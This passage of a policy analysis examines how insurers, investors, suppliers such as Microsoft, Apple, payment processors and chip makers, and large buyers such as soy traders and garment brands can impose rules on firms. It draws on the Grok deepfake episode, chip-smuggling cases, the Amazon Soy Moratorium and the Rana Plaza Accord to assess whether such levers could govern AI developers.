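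Another objection is that firms cannot buy cover that nobody sells, so a law requiring $100 billion of insurance would in effect ban frontier development. Governments have dealt with this problem before by covering losses above what private insurers could pay, for nuclear accidents from 1957 and for terrorism from 2002. CSIS supports a similar backstop for AI but doubts that the nuclear scheme would transfer easily. The United States has about a hundred commercial reactors in known places under one regulator, whereas a faulty model could harm thousands of unrelated businesses at once. A badly designed backstop could also encourage risk-taking at public expense.

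Schwarcz and Wolff also worry that governments will wait for insurers instead of making rules. Congress did not pass a general law on reporting cyberattacks on critical infrastructure until 2022, ten years after the Homeland Security meeting. Schwarcz and Wolff want mandatory audits, tests and incident reports for AI now. Their proposal is compatible with Trout's, which also supports disclosure rules because they would give insurers the data they lack. They still disagree about whether insurers would use the data to make AI safer.

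Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which could profit from a mandate. He says he completed the research before joining and that the company did not fund it.

### Investors and lenders

Lenders can require borrowers to buy insurance even when the law does not. According to Trout, bank loans often require cover against terrorism, so major construction projects stalled when insurers withdrew it after the attacks of September 2001. A bank financing a data centre could similarly require the borrower to carry AI liability cover. However, it would have little reason to require cover for harm that did not threaten repayment.

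The planned share offerings of Anthropic and OpenAI have drawn attention to the gaps in their insurance. Hindustan Times reports that insurers sell policies to the major AI companies partly to reassure nervous investors and regulators. Even a small policy shows that an outsider has examined the risk and put money behind its judgement. The offerings should also give investors more information, since American law requires companies to disclose material risks when they sell shares to the public. But it is hard to find a case in which investors made a frontier developer delay a model or run another safety test.

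Insurance for directors could put more personal pressure on executives. David Sacks, a venture capitalist on a White House AI task force, suggested it could strengthen the White House Accord. If staff reported a safety problem internally under the accord, an insurer might sometimes refuse to cover the directors. Directors would then have a strong reason to fix reported problems, but also a reason to discourage staff from reporting them.

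Shareholder pressure can also reduce spending on safety. *The Current State of Cyber Insurance and Regulation* (Erkan-Barlow and Wells-Dietel, 2023) reviewed research on information security and found that managers have an incentive to postpone security spending to meet the market's earnings expectations. Venture capitalists also favor risk, because a fund can lose money on most of its start-ups and still profit if one or two succeed spectacularly.

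## Contract terms and the power to cut off supply

Insurers and investors influence a firm through the price of insurance and capital. A supplier can act more directly by cutting off the computing, model or payment service that the firm depends on. But it must first find out that the firm has breached its contract, and it must be willing to lose the sale.

### From the contract to the cut-off

An acceptable-use policy sets out what a customer may not do with a service. TechTarget's *Business vs. provider* lists the usual prohibitions at AI providers, including writing malware, deceiving people and tampering with the provider's safeguards. Providers often keep the detailed list in a separate document that the contract refers to, so they can change it without the customer agreement needed to amend the contract. A provider can therefore ban a new kind of misuse quickly, or relax an existing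 ban just as quickly.

Suppose a developer sells access to its model to a software company, which builds a writing tool and sells it to marketing agencies. The developer wants to prevent fake product reviews. It could proceed in six steps:

1. Its acceptable-use policy forbids fake reviews.
2. Before the sale, a know-your-customer check establishes who the software company is and what it wants the model for.
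3. A flow-down term obliges the software company to put the same ban into its contracts with the agencies.
4. Automated filters monitor the text going into and out of the model, and other tools look for unusual patterns of use.
5. If the monitoring finds fake reviews, the developer warns the software company and sets a deadline for stopping them.
6. If the reviews continue, the developer suspends the software company's access.

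The know-your-customer check catches only buyers who already look suspicious, and a respectable buyer may change its plans after signing. The warning protects customers when filters misread innocent text, as they sometimes do, but it also gives a guilty customer time to find another supplier. Suspending the software company would also cut off every honest agency that uses the writing tool, so the developer may hesitate to do it over one agency's reviews.

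### Why control weakens with distance

The developer has no contract with the agencies, so it depends on the software company to enforce the ban. If the agencies pass the tool on to freelancers, who write for online shops, the ban has to pass through four links. If the chance of enforcement at each link is 80%, the chance that the ban holds through all four is 0.8⁴, or 41%. Raising that to 80% would require about a 95% chance of enforcement at each link.

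This calculation assumes that the links are independent and that nobody chooses a supplier because it is lax. A shop that wants fake reviews will look for a freelancer who does not ask questions, so for deliberate misuse the true figure could be well below 41%.

Information also gets lost along the supply chain. Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026), in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, observe that developers know their models' weaknesses but not how people will use them, while users know the use but may not know the weaknesses. Firms keep some of this information secret for commercial reasons. In other cases a firm does not realise that it has created a risk, or the risk appears only when its technology is combined with another firm's. A flow-down term does not solve the last two problems, because a firm cannot warn others about a risk it has not noticed.

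AI agents make this harder. In *Regulating AI Agents*, Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) argue that agents widen the knowledge gap between model developers, system builders and the firms using the systems. Reed and colleagues note that an agent can also bring in other agents and tools while it works. Each addition adds a link to the supply chain, possibly without anyone having negotiated terms for it.

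A developer that runs the model itself can check for violations directly, because every request reaches its computers however many resellers stand in between. If it caught 60% of violations, independently of what the four links did, the ban would hold in about 76% of cases instead of 41%. But many business customers will buy a service only if the supplier promises not to look at their data.

### What Microsoft could and could not see

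In September 2025 Microsoft disabled cloud storage and AI services used by a unit of Israel's defence ministry. The case is unusually well documented, and it shows what a supplier can learn about how its services are used when it has promised not to look at customers' data.

Microsoft had already investigated once, after press reports and staff complaints about military use of its products in Gaza. In May, Microsoft (2025) announced that it had interviewed dozens of employees, assessed documents and hired an outside firm, and had found no evidence that Israel's defense ministry had broken its terms. It added that it could not see how customers used its software on their own servers, or what the ministry did on other companies' clouds.

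On 6 August 2025 the Guardian, working with +972 Magazine and Local Call, reported that Unit 8200, Israel's military signals intelligence agency, was storing a huge collection of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's Azure cloud platform. Microsoft's terms forbid mass surveillance of civilians. On 15 August the company announced a second review, led by the law firm Covington & Burling. Its president, Brad Smith, told staff on 25 September in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* (2025) that the review had found evidence for parts of the story, including the Israeli defence ministry's use of storage in the Netherlands and of AI services.

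The reviewers worked from Microsoft's own financial statements, internal documents and messages, and never opened the ministry's files. Such records can show how much storage a customer bought, where it is and what Microsoft's staff discussed with the customer, but not what a stored file contains. Smith thanked the Guardian because its sources had information that Microsoft could not access without breaking its privacy commitments.

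The two reviews had much the same powers but reached different results. Before the second, journalists had named a unit, a kind of data and a way of storing it, so the team knew what to look for. This suggests that a supplier with no access to content is poor at discovering misuse but can often confirm a specific allegation.

Some of the missing knowledge may have been inside Microsoft. The Decoder's *Microsoft tightens rules for conflict zones* (2026) cites a report in the Israeli newspaper Globes that Microsoft headquarters had investigated whether the company's Israeli subsidiary was open enough about the ministry's use of Microsoft systems. The subsidiary's head left in May 2026. A supplier's local sales staff may know a customer well but have strong reasons not to ask difficult questions about it.

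The suspension probably came too late to stop the surveillance. Sources quoted in *Microsoft blocks Israel’s use of its technology in mass surveillance of Palestinians*, a Guardian report reprinted by the Irish Examiner, said the collection held as much as 8,000 terabytes. Unit 8200 appears to have moved it out of the Netherlands within days of the August article, about seven weeks before Microsoft announced the suspension. Intelligence sources said the unit planned to transfer it to Amazon Web Services. Neither Amazon nor the Israeli military responded to the Guardian's request for comment. To act faster, Microsoft would have had to rely on a newspaper story it had not checked. The company also gave the ministry a chance to show that its use was legitimate.

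Amazon may not have been free to follow Microsoft's example. In 2021, it and Google signed a cloud contract with Israel known as Project Nimbus. Leaked documents described by the Business and Human Rights Resource Centre indicate that the two companies are barred from suspending or withdrawing Israel's access, even if it violates their terms of service. The Wire adds that this applies even if the companies later change their policies. Google disputes the account and says its acceptable-use policy governs the contract. If the documents are accurate, a sufficiently valuable customer can get a supplier to give up the power to cut off service before the contract starts, and a supplier that agrees wins business from one that refuses.

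Microsoft kept most of its relationship with the ministry. Its *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up*, published in 2026, confirms that it still provides software, cloud services and AI services such as translation. The company is also tightening its checks before it signs national security contracts, and it has opened a channel for employees to report misuse anonymously. Both changes make sense for a supplier that will not read its customers' data, since they collect information before the sale and from its own staff. They would help less against a customer that hides its purpose during the checks and from Microsoft's employees.

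### A card processor and an app store

Payment and distribution suppliers need to see less than a cloud provider does, because they can usually try the app or visit the website like anyone else. Suppliers nevertheless behaved very differently in two cases involving sexual images of real people.

Civitai is a large site where people share image-generating models. The news site 404 Media had repeatedly shown that people used Civitai to make sexual images of others without their consent. In spring 2025, under pressure from payment processors, Civitai banned several kinds of sexual content. It also stopped creators from earning money on images of real people and made those images harder to find, according to 404 Media's *Payment Processors Force AI Site Civitai to Remove Incest and Diapers*.

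This did not satisfy Civitai's card processor. Its *Credit Card Payments Pausing May 23, 2025* (2025) told users they would soon be unable to buy memberships or the site's currency by card. An update reported that the processor had left a day early, without warning. Civitai then banned content depicting real people altogether. The processor was probably not the only reason, since Civitai also cited increasingly strict regulation in a statement quoted in *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow*.

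Civitai promised its users cryptocurrency payments and bank transfers within a week, and a new card processor within a month. It still changed its rules, perhaps because any new processor would have asked for the same changes. A customer gains little by switching suppliers when every likely replacement has the same rule. The few companies that handle most online payments have prompted such changes before. After Visa and Mastercard withdrew from Pornhub, the site removed millions of videos within days, according to Payment Expert (2026).

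Around New Year 2026, users of Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, began producing large numbers of sexualised images of real women and children. The Center for Countering Digital Hate examined 20,000 images Grok made between 29 December and 8 January and found 101 sexualised images of children. From this it estimated that Grok had made about 23,000 such images in total, as The Verge's *Payment processors were against CSAM until Grok started making it* reports. If the sample was random, the sampling error is roughly 20% either way, so the true number would still be in the tens of thousands. Musk said he was not aware of any naked images of minors.

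Payment companies had policed child abuse material aggressively for years, but The Verge accused them in a headline of making an exception for Grok. On 9 January xAI restricted image generation on X, Musk's social network, to paying subscribers, while leaving it free in the separate Grok app, according to Bloomberg's *XAI Limits Grok Images After Uproar Over Sexualized Content* (2026). This gave payment companies a more direct part in the business, because X users now had to pay to generate images there.

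The app stores seemed equally passive at first. Three US senators warned Apple and Google, in a letter published by Senator Ron Wyden's office, that inaction would make a mockery of their moderation practices. CBS News' *Apple, Google face pressure to remove X and Grok* reports that nearly 30 advocacy groups asked the companies to remove X and Grok, and that neither company immediately replied to a request for comment.

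Apple was putting pressure on xAI in private. In a letter to the senators dated 30 January, which NBC News later obtained, Apple said it had found both X and Grok in breach of its guidelines and demanded plans for moderating content. According to The Next Web's *Apple secretly threatened to pull Grok from the App Store*, Apple rejected a first update as too weak. It then judged that X had largely fixed its problems but that Grok had not, and warned that it might remove Grok. Apple approved a later version.

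Apple's threat may explain some of the restrictions that xAI announced that month, but xAI was also under pressure from Malaysia and Indonesia, which had banned Grok, and from California, which had opened an investigation. NBC News found that reworded requests could still get past some of the restrictions. Clubic's *Malgré ses promesses, Grok continue d’héberger des deepfakes sexuels non consentis* (2026) reports that Wired found dozens of non-consensual sexual deepfakes on Grok's website in June. Apple can remove an app from its store, but it has no such power over a website. Musk's own companies hosted the images on X and Grok.com, so no independent host at that point in the chain could refuse them.

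Apple also made its threat much less useful as an example by keeping it private. Other developers could not learn from it that Apple enforces the rule, and the public record suggested that Apple did not. A private warning may well be the easiest way to correct one customer, but a shared norm depends on other firms seeing that a breach has consequences.

Apple and Google also have money at stake. Sherman (2026), in *Apple and Google Must Answer for 'Nudify' Apps*, cites a Tech Transparency Project estimate that the two companies made $3.9 billion from apps that can create fake nude images. Sherman runs campaigns for UltraViolet, one of the groups that had demanded Grok's removal. She counts Grok among these apps, and people use it for many other purposes, so the figure overstates what the stores earn from the images. But it roughly indicates the revenue they would risk by removing every app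 with this capability. In December 2026 both stores still carried Grok.

### When the customer belongs to a competitor

OpenAI's plan to end Cursor's access to its models after SpaceX bought Cursor's maker shows how a supplier can also use this power to compete. OpenAI relied on its right to cancel after a change of control, so it did not have to show that Cursor had misused a model or give Cursor a chance to answer an accusation.

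Outsiders cannot tell how much OpenAI acted out of its stated distrust of Musk's companies and how much out of rivalry with them. A good test would be whether OpenAI also drops customers that have a similar record but do not compete with it.

This ambiguity could make later safety enforcement less effective. Customers who think a supplier may cut them off for commercial reasons have reason to keep a second supplier ready. A coding assistant that can switch between several developers' models loses some quality when one developer cuts it off, but it stays in business. It would be just as well prepared if the developer cut it off over a real safety breach.

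Contracts could reduce the problem by separating the two kinds of termination. They could require a supplier that ends a contract for a safety breach to name the term that was broken, present its evidence and let an independent arbitrator review the decision. This would slow enforcement, so the supplier would also need the right to suspend access immediately when the danger is serious.

### After a chip leaves the seller

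After delivering its chips, a chip maker has even less control than a cloud provider. Nvidia sells many of its processors to companies that build them into servers and may then sell the servers to a distributor or a data centre. Nvidia can know whom it sold to, how many chips it shipped and what the buyer said about their destination. It may learn more if someone asks for technical support. It does not normally see what the chips compute or who rents them.

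American export controls, which restrict sales of advanced AI chips to China, provide the best test of how well sellers know their buyers. Violating these controls is a crime, and authorities in the United States and Singapore brought several cases in 2025 and 2026.

| Case | Goods involved | Charges |
|---|---|---|
| Singapore, February 2025 | Servers worth about $390 million, which may have contained Nvidia chips | Fraud, for allegedly misleading suppliers about the final user |
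| Florida, November 2025 | 400 Nvidia A100 chips shipped to China; authorities stopped later shipments of ten supercomputers and 50 H200 chips | Conspiracy to break export controls, smuggling and money laundering |
| Texas, December 2025 | At least $160 million of H100 and H200 chips, exported or intended for export | Smuggling and unlawful exports; one company and its owner pleaded guilty |
| New York, March 2026 | About $2.5 billion of servers sold to a company in South-East Asia, with at least $510 million allegedly diverted to China | Conspiracy to break export controls, smuggling and conspiracy to defraud the United States |

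The New York case is the most troubling for private enforcement. One of the three defendants was a co-founder of Supermicro, the company that made the servers. Prosecutors did not charge the company, but they allege that the defendants misled its compliance staff. If the allegations are true, people inside the firm defeated both its know-your-customer procedure and its inspection of the buyer.

These cases show that large quantities of chips can get past sellers even when the people involved risk prison, a threat that a purely private rule against reselling would lack. They don't show what share of diverted chips sellers catch, because the successful diversions remain unknown.

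Location verification could tell a seller where its chips are after delivery. In one method, a trusted server sends a message to a chip and times the reply. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond. If the round trip takes 10 milliseconds, the signal had at most 5 milliseconds in each direction, so the chip is no more than 1,000 kilometres away. Slow equipment or an indirect cable makes the chip seem farther away than it is, so the method works best with servers close to the approved site. It cannot identify who is using the chip over the internet.

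The Chip Security Act, a bill introduced in the US Congress in May 2025, proposed requiring location verification for exported advanced chips. Supporters want sellers to find out about diverted chips soon after delivery. Nvidia has argued against building remote controls into its hardware, saying that attackers could exploit a "kill switch" and that foreign customers would stop trusting the product. The commercial worry is real, since China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia in July 2025 over alleged security risks in its H20 chip. But the objection is much stronger against a kill switch than against a location check, which does not need the power to disable the chip.

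In December 2025 Reuters reported that Nvidia had built location software that customers could choose to install. A smuggler would not install it, but the software could be of some use if a seller made installation a condition of sale and questioned buyers whose chips stopped reporting. The seller's main sanction would still be to refuse future orders.

### What makes a supplier act

Microsoft, Civitai's card processor and Apple all acted after publicity. Publicity was not sufficient, since the payment companies named by The Verge faced the same news about Grok as Apple did. It may also look more important than it is, because unreported suspensions and threats are missing from the record. Apple's threat would have been missing too if NBC News had not obtained the letter.

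Pressure from staff was strongest at Microsoft. Employees and outside activists protested at its American headquarters and at one of its European data centres, and investors also objected. Employees can keep pressing an issue after news coverage fades, and a company that competes for engineers has reason to listen to them. But staff pressure works only where employees care about the harm and can see their employer's part in it. A card processor's employees, for example, may never have heard of a particular website among the company's thousands of customers.

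Legal exposure can prompt suppliers that have no such staff to act. In August 2025 a group of state attorneys general, including Kentucky's Coleman and Massachusetts's Campbell, pressed payment platforms to avoid complicity in sexual deepfakes. Most legal action over Grok, however, has targeted the firms that made it. Two attorneys general sued Musk's companies in November 2026, according to AsiaOne's *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualised images* (2026). Such a lawsuit gives the developer a reason to change its product, but gives suppliers a much weaker reason to stop doing business with the developer.

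The customer's value to the supplier probably explains much of the remaining difference. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a processor earns $100,000 a year from a website, and keeping it as a customer carries a 2% yearly chance of a $10 million fine. The expected fine is $200,000 a year, so the processor drops the site. If the site brought in $20 million a year, the processor would keep it even if the fine were certain. A small site like Civitai fits the first case, and Musk's companies are closer to the second.

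## Standards that large buyers impose on their suppliers

Buyers can also put pressure on their suppliers. A garment brand or a grain trader may deal with thousands of factories or farms. If the largest buyers adopt a common standard, inspect their suppliers and refuse to deal with those that fail, a few companies can govern an industry without owning the suppliers.

Buyers have to act together because otherwise a supplier rejected by one can sell to another. If buyers with half the market refuse soy from newly cleared forest, farmers who clear forest can sell to the other half, perhaps at a small discount. If buyers with 90% of the market refuse it, the remaining buyers may not be able to take all the rejected soy and can demand a much lower price. A common standard also means suppliers don't need a separate inspection for every customer.

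### Satellite checks on Brazilian soy

In 2006 Greenpeace published a report that linked chicken eaten in Europe to soy grown on cleared land in the Amazon. It named three American traders, Cargill, Bunge and ADM. *Brazil's Amazon Soy Moratorium* (Rausch) reports that the consumer brands Greenpeace had targeted demanded immediate action from the traders. That July, two Brazilian trade associations whose members handled about 90% of the soy grown in the Amazon announced the Soy Moratorium, a two-year ban on buying soy from newly deforested land there. They renewed the ban repeatedly and made it indefinite in 2016. They also moved the cut-off date for clearing from July 2006 to July 2008, to match a revision of Brazil's Forest Code.

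A working group of traders, environmental organisations and government agencies ran the checks. Each year it commissioned maps of where soy was growing and compared them with the government's satellite record of deforestation, looking for clearings larger than 25 hectares in municipalities with more than 5,000 hectares of soy. It used a public land registry to help identify the farms, then listed those in breach. Every trader had to consult the list before buying.

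Two features made the ban hard to get around. It applied to the whole property, so a farmer could not sell soy from the older fields to a signatory and the rest to someone else. And land cleared after July 2008 was permanently ineligible, whereas a farmer who breaks the Forest Code can eventually return to compliance. Rausch, Reis and colleagues (2026), in *The rise and fall of the Amazon Soy Moratorium*, argue that this permanence gave people a stronger reason not to acquire such land. It also discouraged speculators from clearing forest for cattle pasture that they hoped to sell to soy growers later.

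### How much forest the ban saved

By 2018/19, less than 2% of the soy area was in breach of the ban. That figure doesn't show how much forest the ban saved, because deforestation was already falling in 2006 and the government was also tightening enforcement.

*Brazil's Amazon Soy Moratorium reduced deforestation* (Heilmayr, Rausch and colleagues, 2020) used satellite data from 2002 to 2016 to separate the ban's effect from the effects of these other causes. It compared deforestation before and after 2006, on land suitable and unsuitable for soy, and in the Amazon and the neighbouring Cerrado, a savanna where the ban did not apply.

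After 2006, the yearly deforestation rate in the Amazon fell by 0.98 percentage points more on soy-suitable land than on other land. In the Cerrado, where the ban did not apply, the gap was 0.42 points, so something else, such as government enforcement, must have caused that part of the decline. Subtracting that gap leaves an estimated effect of 0.56 points for the ban. The full statistical model, which also adjusts for differences between places and years, gives an effect of 0.66 points, plus or minus 0.32.

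Farmers and ranchers cleared about 1.1% of the soy-suitable forest in the Amazon each year during the ban's first decade. Without the ban, they would have cleared almost 1.8% a year. Heilmayr and colleagues calculate that the ban reduced deforestation on this land by 35% and saved about 18,000 square kilometres of forest, though the true area could plausibly be anywhere from half to one and a half times that. The ban explains about a quarter of the fall in the deforestation rate on this land since the early 2000s.

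The ban's effect depended heavily on whether anyone could detect violations. Heilmayr and colleagues compared places with different combinations of the ban, the working group's satellite checks and the public land registry.

| What applied | Fall in the yearly deforestation rate (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Registry only | 0.05 (not distinguishable from zero) |
| Ban only | 0.16 (not distinguishable from zero) |
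| Ban and satellite checks | 1.14 |
| Ban and registry | 1.15 |
| Ban, satellite checks and registry | 1.53 |

The traders' threat and the registry each achieved little without the other, because the threat depended on someone being able to link a clearing to a farm. Some of this pattern may reflect which farmers chose to register, since those who wanted to sell to the big traders had more reason to. Even so, the traders clearly relied on the state's deforestation record and registry to make their penalty work.

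A Brazilian competition institute claims in a study that the ban did not reduce Amazon deforestation, and agribusiness used the study in court. Specialists told Repórter Brasil that the study's method was flawed (*Estudo opõe ruralistas e ambientalistas no STF*, 2026).

High compliance with a standard doesn't prove that the standard changed suppliers' behavior, as palm oil in Indonesia shows. The industry's structure should favor buyers, since 2,644 plantations supply 1,222 mills, which sell to only 32 groups of refining companies. Many of these companies have promised to avoid palm oil from deforested land. Stigler, Grabs and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-deforestation commitments in Indonesia's palm oil sector achieve high compliance*, found that yearly deforestation on plantations linked to a mill owner with such a promise fell from 7.10% before 2013 to 0.48% in 2018–2020. But it fell almost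 as much, from 7.12% to 0.62%, on plantations linked to owners without one, so the promises had no detectable effect. Stigler and colleagues think economic conditions and government policy had reduced growers' incentive and ability to clear forest.

The same comparison for refiners, which buy palm oil from mills they don't own, is less reliable because the two groups of plantations were already following different trends. Stigler and colleagues also found that a refiner's link with a mill had a 47% chance of lasting to the next year, compared with 96% for a link through ownership. A buyer that changes suppliers so often has little time to influence any of them.

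### Where the clearing went

Leakage occurs when business moves from firms that keep a norm to firms that do not. In the soy trade, it would mean that farmers cleared forest elsewhere or sold to traders outside the agreement, so that losses in one place offset part of the forest saved in another.

An early study, reported in Mongabay's *Saving the Amazon has come at the cost of Cerrado deforestation* (2018), compared two Brazilian states. Between 2003 and 2015, deforestation fell from 7.8% to 2.5% a year in Pará, in the Amazon, but rose from 0.36% to 0.8% a year in Tocantins, in the Cerrado. The researchers attributed this partly to soy and cattle moving from Pará to Tocantins.

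Heilmayr and colleagues found no leakage of this kind. Soy-suitable land just inside the Cerrado lost no more forest than similar land farther from the boundary, though it should have lost more if the ban had pushed farmers across. Moffette and Gibbs, in *Agricultural Displacement and Deforestation Leakage in the Brazilian Legal Amazon*, found that soy did spread across the boundary, but mainly onto existing pasture. Neither result rules out leakage over longer distances through changes in prices.

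In *Leakage does not fully offset soy supply-chain efforts to reduce deforestation*, Villoria, Garrett and colleagues (2022) simulated world agricultural markets to capture those distant effects. In their simulation, the ban saved 409,000 hectares in the Amazon between 2011 and 2016, but about half of that leaked to other parts of Brazil. Another 3% leaked abroad, leaving a worldwide saving of about 180,000 hectares. Leakage within Brazil was high because signatories dominated the soy market in municipalities that held only 10% of the country's forest.

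The figure of one half is less certain than the evidence from the boundary because it comes from a simulation that depends on assumptions about how farmers respond to prices. But the boundary evidence can't show the effects that the simulation was designed to find. Together, the studies suggest that leakage substantially weakened the ban but didn't cancel it.

Soy could also reach signatories through middlemen. *Addressing indirect sourcing in zero deforestation commodity supply chains* reports that only 45% of traders wrote the cut-off date and compliance with the ban into their contracts with indirect suppliers. The other traders' contracts lacked these terms, which would have extended the ban one step further up the supply chain.

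### How the ban lost its members

Soy growers had long objected that the ban was stricter than the law. The Forest Code lets an Amazon landowner clear up to 20% of a property, but the traders rejected soy from any land cleared after July 2008. The growers had no vote on the ban and received no compensation for it.

Some state governments supported them. In 2024 Mato Grosso passed a law that denied tax incentives to companies whose buying rules went beyond the Forest Code. A Supreme Court justice suspended it, then in April 2025 allowed the central provision to take effect on 1 January 2026, according to an opinion in the STF's *ADI 7774 MC-REF / MT* (2025). *End of soy moratorium could add 1.4m hectares to Amazon deforestation* (Bouças, 2026) reports that Rondônia, Tocantins and Maranhão passed similar laws.

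Brazil's competition authority, CADE, also challenged the ban. In August 2025 its investigators began proceedings against the two associations and about 30 companies, arguing that rivals who jointly set conditions for buying soy were acting as a cartel. They also ordered the traders to suspend the ban. Swissinfo's *Sustainable soy* reports that the order also required the working group to stop its audits and take its documents off the internet. A court blocked the order within days. Bloomberg Law's *Brazil Regulator Agrees to Keep Amazon Soy Ban Through 2025* (2025) reports that at the end of September CADE's tribunal let the ban continue until the end of the year.

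The tax law appears to have been decisive. Abiove, the association of soy processors and traders, announced its withdrawal on 5 January 2026, four days after the law took effect, according to Brasil de Fato's *Brazil's agribusiness giants quit Soy Moratorium, raising deforestation risks in the Amazon* (2026). Reuters' *Major Brazilian grain traders quit Amazon conservation pact* calls the tax change a key factor. The growers' association puts the traders' tax benefits at 4.7 billion reais between 2019 and 2024, according to UkrAgroConsult's *Brazil's soy sustainability agreement threatened by antitrust investigation*. That is almost 800 million reais a year. The growers had an interest in a high number, but even half as much would have been a lot of money to give up to keep a voluntary commitment.

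Individual companies could have stayed in Brazil's soy moratorium and given up the tax breaks, but by July none remained on its list of signatories, according to Mongabay's *End of Brazil's soy moratorium risks millions of hectares of Amazon rainforest* (2026). A trader that stayed alone would have paid more tax than its rivals and saved little forest, because they would have bought the soy it refused.

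The foreign customers who had demanded the ban had also become a smaller part of the market. Villoria and colleagues report that the European Union's share of Brazil's soy exports fell from 18% in 2011 to 9% in 2017, while China's rose from 68% to 82%. A trader that loses a European supermarket's goodwill now risks a much smaller part of its sales.

On 12 August 2026 the Supreme Court upheld the state tax laws and ruled that the ban itself was constitutional (Sá Pessoa, *Brazil Supreme Court upholds laws that led to downfall of Amazon soy*, 2026). It also ordered an end to all cases based on the claim that the ban was illegal. CADE dismissed its case in September without deciding whether the traders had broken competition law. It rejected the growers' last appeal on 7 October and fined them for trying to delay the outcome (Lefosse Advogados, *Soy Moratorium*, 2026).

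Traders are therefore free to revive the ban, but several states may charge them for doing so. Associated Press (2026) noted that Abiove welcomed the ruling and referred to the ban in the past tense. Most of the companies that left still have their own deforestation policies. But without a shared list, each company has to check farms itself, and a farmer turned away by one can try another.

Rausch and colleagues expect the end of the ban to cause an extra 1.4 million hectares of deforestation over ten years, give or take about half that amount. Two of them work for Greenpeace and WWF, which defended the ban in court. The growers note that official deforestation alerts fell by 37.5% between August 2025 and May 2026, while the ban was breaking down. That period is too short to settle the matter, because the traders left only in January and land cleared then would take time to become a soy field.

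The evidence weakens the growers' complaint about cost. Rausch and colleagues found no systematic difference between the prices farmers received inside and outside the area of the ban, and estimated that soy farms had enough eligible land to expand by nearly 20%. But leaving the growers with a rule they had not accepted and no share of its benefits was a mistake, because they had the most influence over state legislators.

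### Binding terms after Rana Plaza

On 24 April 2013, Rana Plaza, a building that housed several garment factories near Dhaka, Bangladesh, collapsed and killed more than 1,100 people. Auditors working for foreign buyers had visited factories there but had not assessed the building's structure.

Within weeks, clothing brands and two international union federations, IndustriALL and UNI, signed the Accord on Fire and Building Safety in Bangladesh. More than 200 companies eventually joined this five-year contract, which covered about 1,600 factories. The Accord's engineers inspected each factory for fire, electrical and structural hazards, published their findings and set deadlines for repairs. A factory that refused to make the repairs received warnings and then lost its business with every signatory company at once.

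The first inspections found more than 80,000 hazards, or about 50 per factory. By the spring of 2018, the Accord reported that factories had corrected about 85% of them. That percentage weights all repairs equally, although a new fire door and a strengthened column may prevent very different numbers of deaths.

The Accord also bound the brands. If a brand failed to meet its obligations, the unions could complain to a committee on which brands and unions had equal votes, then take the brand to arbitration. A court in the brand's home country could enforce the award. In 2016 the unions brought two cases, accusing brands of doing too little to get their suppliers' factories repaired. Both brands settled, and one agreed to pay $2.3 million, most of it for repairs at more than 150 factories.

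A factory that cannot afford repairs may hide a hazard instead. The Accord therefore required brands to agree commercial terms that made repairs financially feasible for the factory, such as higher prices, loans or direct payment. Each brand also paid up to $500,000 a year towards the inspections, depending on how much it bought. However, the duty on repairs was vague, and factory owners still paid for much of the work. Mark Anner's *Binding Power* (2018) found that the prices buyers paid to factories fell by 13% in the years after the collapse.

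Several North American retailers, including Walmart and Gap, formed a separate body, the Alliance for Bangladesh Worker Safety. It inspected factories to similar standards and suspended those that did not make repairs. But no union signed its agreement, and workers' representatives could not take a member to arbitration.

When the Alliance closed in December 2018, it reported that its factories had completed 93% of their repairs. On these figures, it did at least as well as the Accord without a binding agreement with unions. The comparison is not a fair test, because both groups counted their own repairs, many factories supplied members of both, and the Alliance's figures may partly reflect pressure from the Accord. Still, the figures suggest that factories made repairs to avoid losing their customers, a threat both groups could make. Arbitration matters more when a brand wants to save money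 or leave, because it gives others a way to hold the brand to its promise.

### Why inspection alone disappoints

Both Bangladeshi schemes back their inspections far more strongly than an ordinary corporate code of conduct does. Richard Locke of MIT and his colleagues studied such ordinary codes using Nike's own audits of more than 800 suppliers in 51 countries. In almost 80% of those factories, working conditions had stayed the same or worsened over time. The results appear in their 2007 work on Nike and in Locke's 2013 book, *The Promise and Limits of Private Power*.

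Locke argues that buyers cause some of the violations they find. A brand that changes an order late and keeps the delivery date pushes the factory towards excessive overtime, which the brand's auditors then record as a breach. Conditions improved much more where audits came with help in scheduling work and raising quality. Factories that accepted this help may already have been better run, so this doesn't prove that the help caused the improvement.

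Laura Boudreau's *Multinational Enforcement of Labor Law* (2024) offers stronger evidence because it reports a randomised trial. Bangladeshi law requires garment factories to have safety committees that include workers, but many factories did not comply properly. Boudreau worked with 29 multinational buyers in the Alliance and 84 of their suppliers. For nearly a year, the buyers enforced the committee requirement at a randomly chosen half of the factories, with the other half as a comparison group.

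Enforcement made the factories comply more closely with the law and improved objective measures of safety. Boudreau found no detectable drop in wages, employment or productivity. The gains came mostly from factories with better management. Poorly managed factories did not improve, and their workers became less satisfied with their jobs.

All 84 factories already depended on buyers who had shown they would suspend a supplier over safety, so the trial shows what those buyers can add by enforcing one more rule. A buyer with less leverage might achieve less. The rule was also already law. As with soy, the private buyers were most effective when they enforced a rule the state had defined.

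### Could buyers govern AI developers?

Buyer-led standards seem to work best under five conditions: a few buyers control most of the market, they can see whether a supplier complies, rejected suppliers have nowhere else to sell, buyers share the cost, and binding terms stop buyers from abandoning the standard. The evidence is strongest for visible compliance, because the soy ban had no measurable effect without monitoring or registration. It is weakest for binding terms, because the Alliance reported good results without giving unions a right to enforce its terms. But the soy traders' exit shows that a voluntary commitment can collapse quickly when it becomes expensive.

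Four kinds of purchase in the AI supply chain meet these conditions to different degrees.

| Purchase | Who could set the standard | What the buyer can check | Where else the seller can go |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | A few cloud companies and developers | The chips it receives, but not the maker's other sales | Other companies that want advanced chips |
| Cloud computing | A few frontier developers | Security at the data centre, if the contract allows inspection | Other developers and ordinary business customers |
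| AI models for businesses | Thousands of companies | How the model performs on the company's own tasks | Other companies and consumers |
| Government procurement | A few large agencies in each country | Whatever the contract opens to inspection | Private customers and other governments |

Buyers of AI chips are concentrated, as the theory requires, but supply is even more concentrated. A cloud company could ask Nvidia to vet its other customers more carefully. If Nvidia refused, the cloud company could enforce the request only by giving up processors that its competitors would buy. It would also gain little from the checks, because smuggled chips mostly harm other people.

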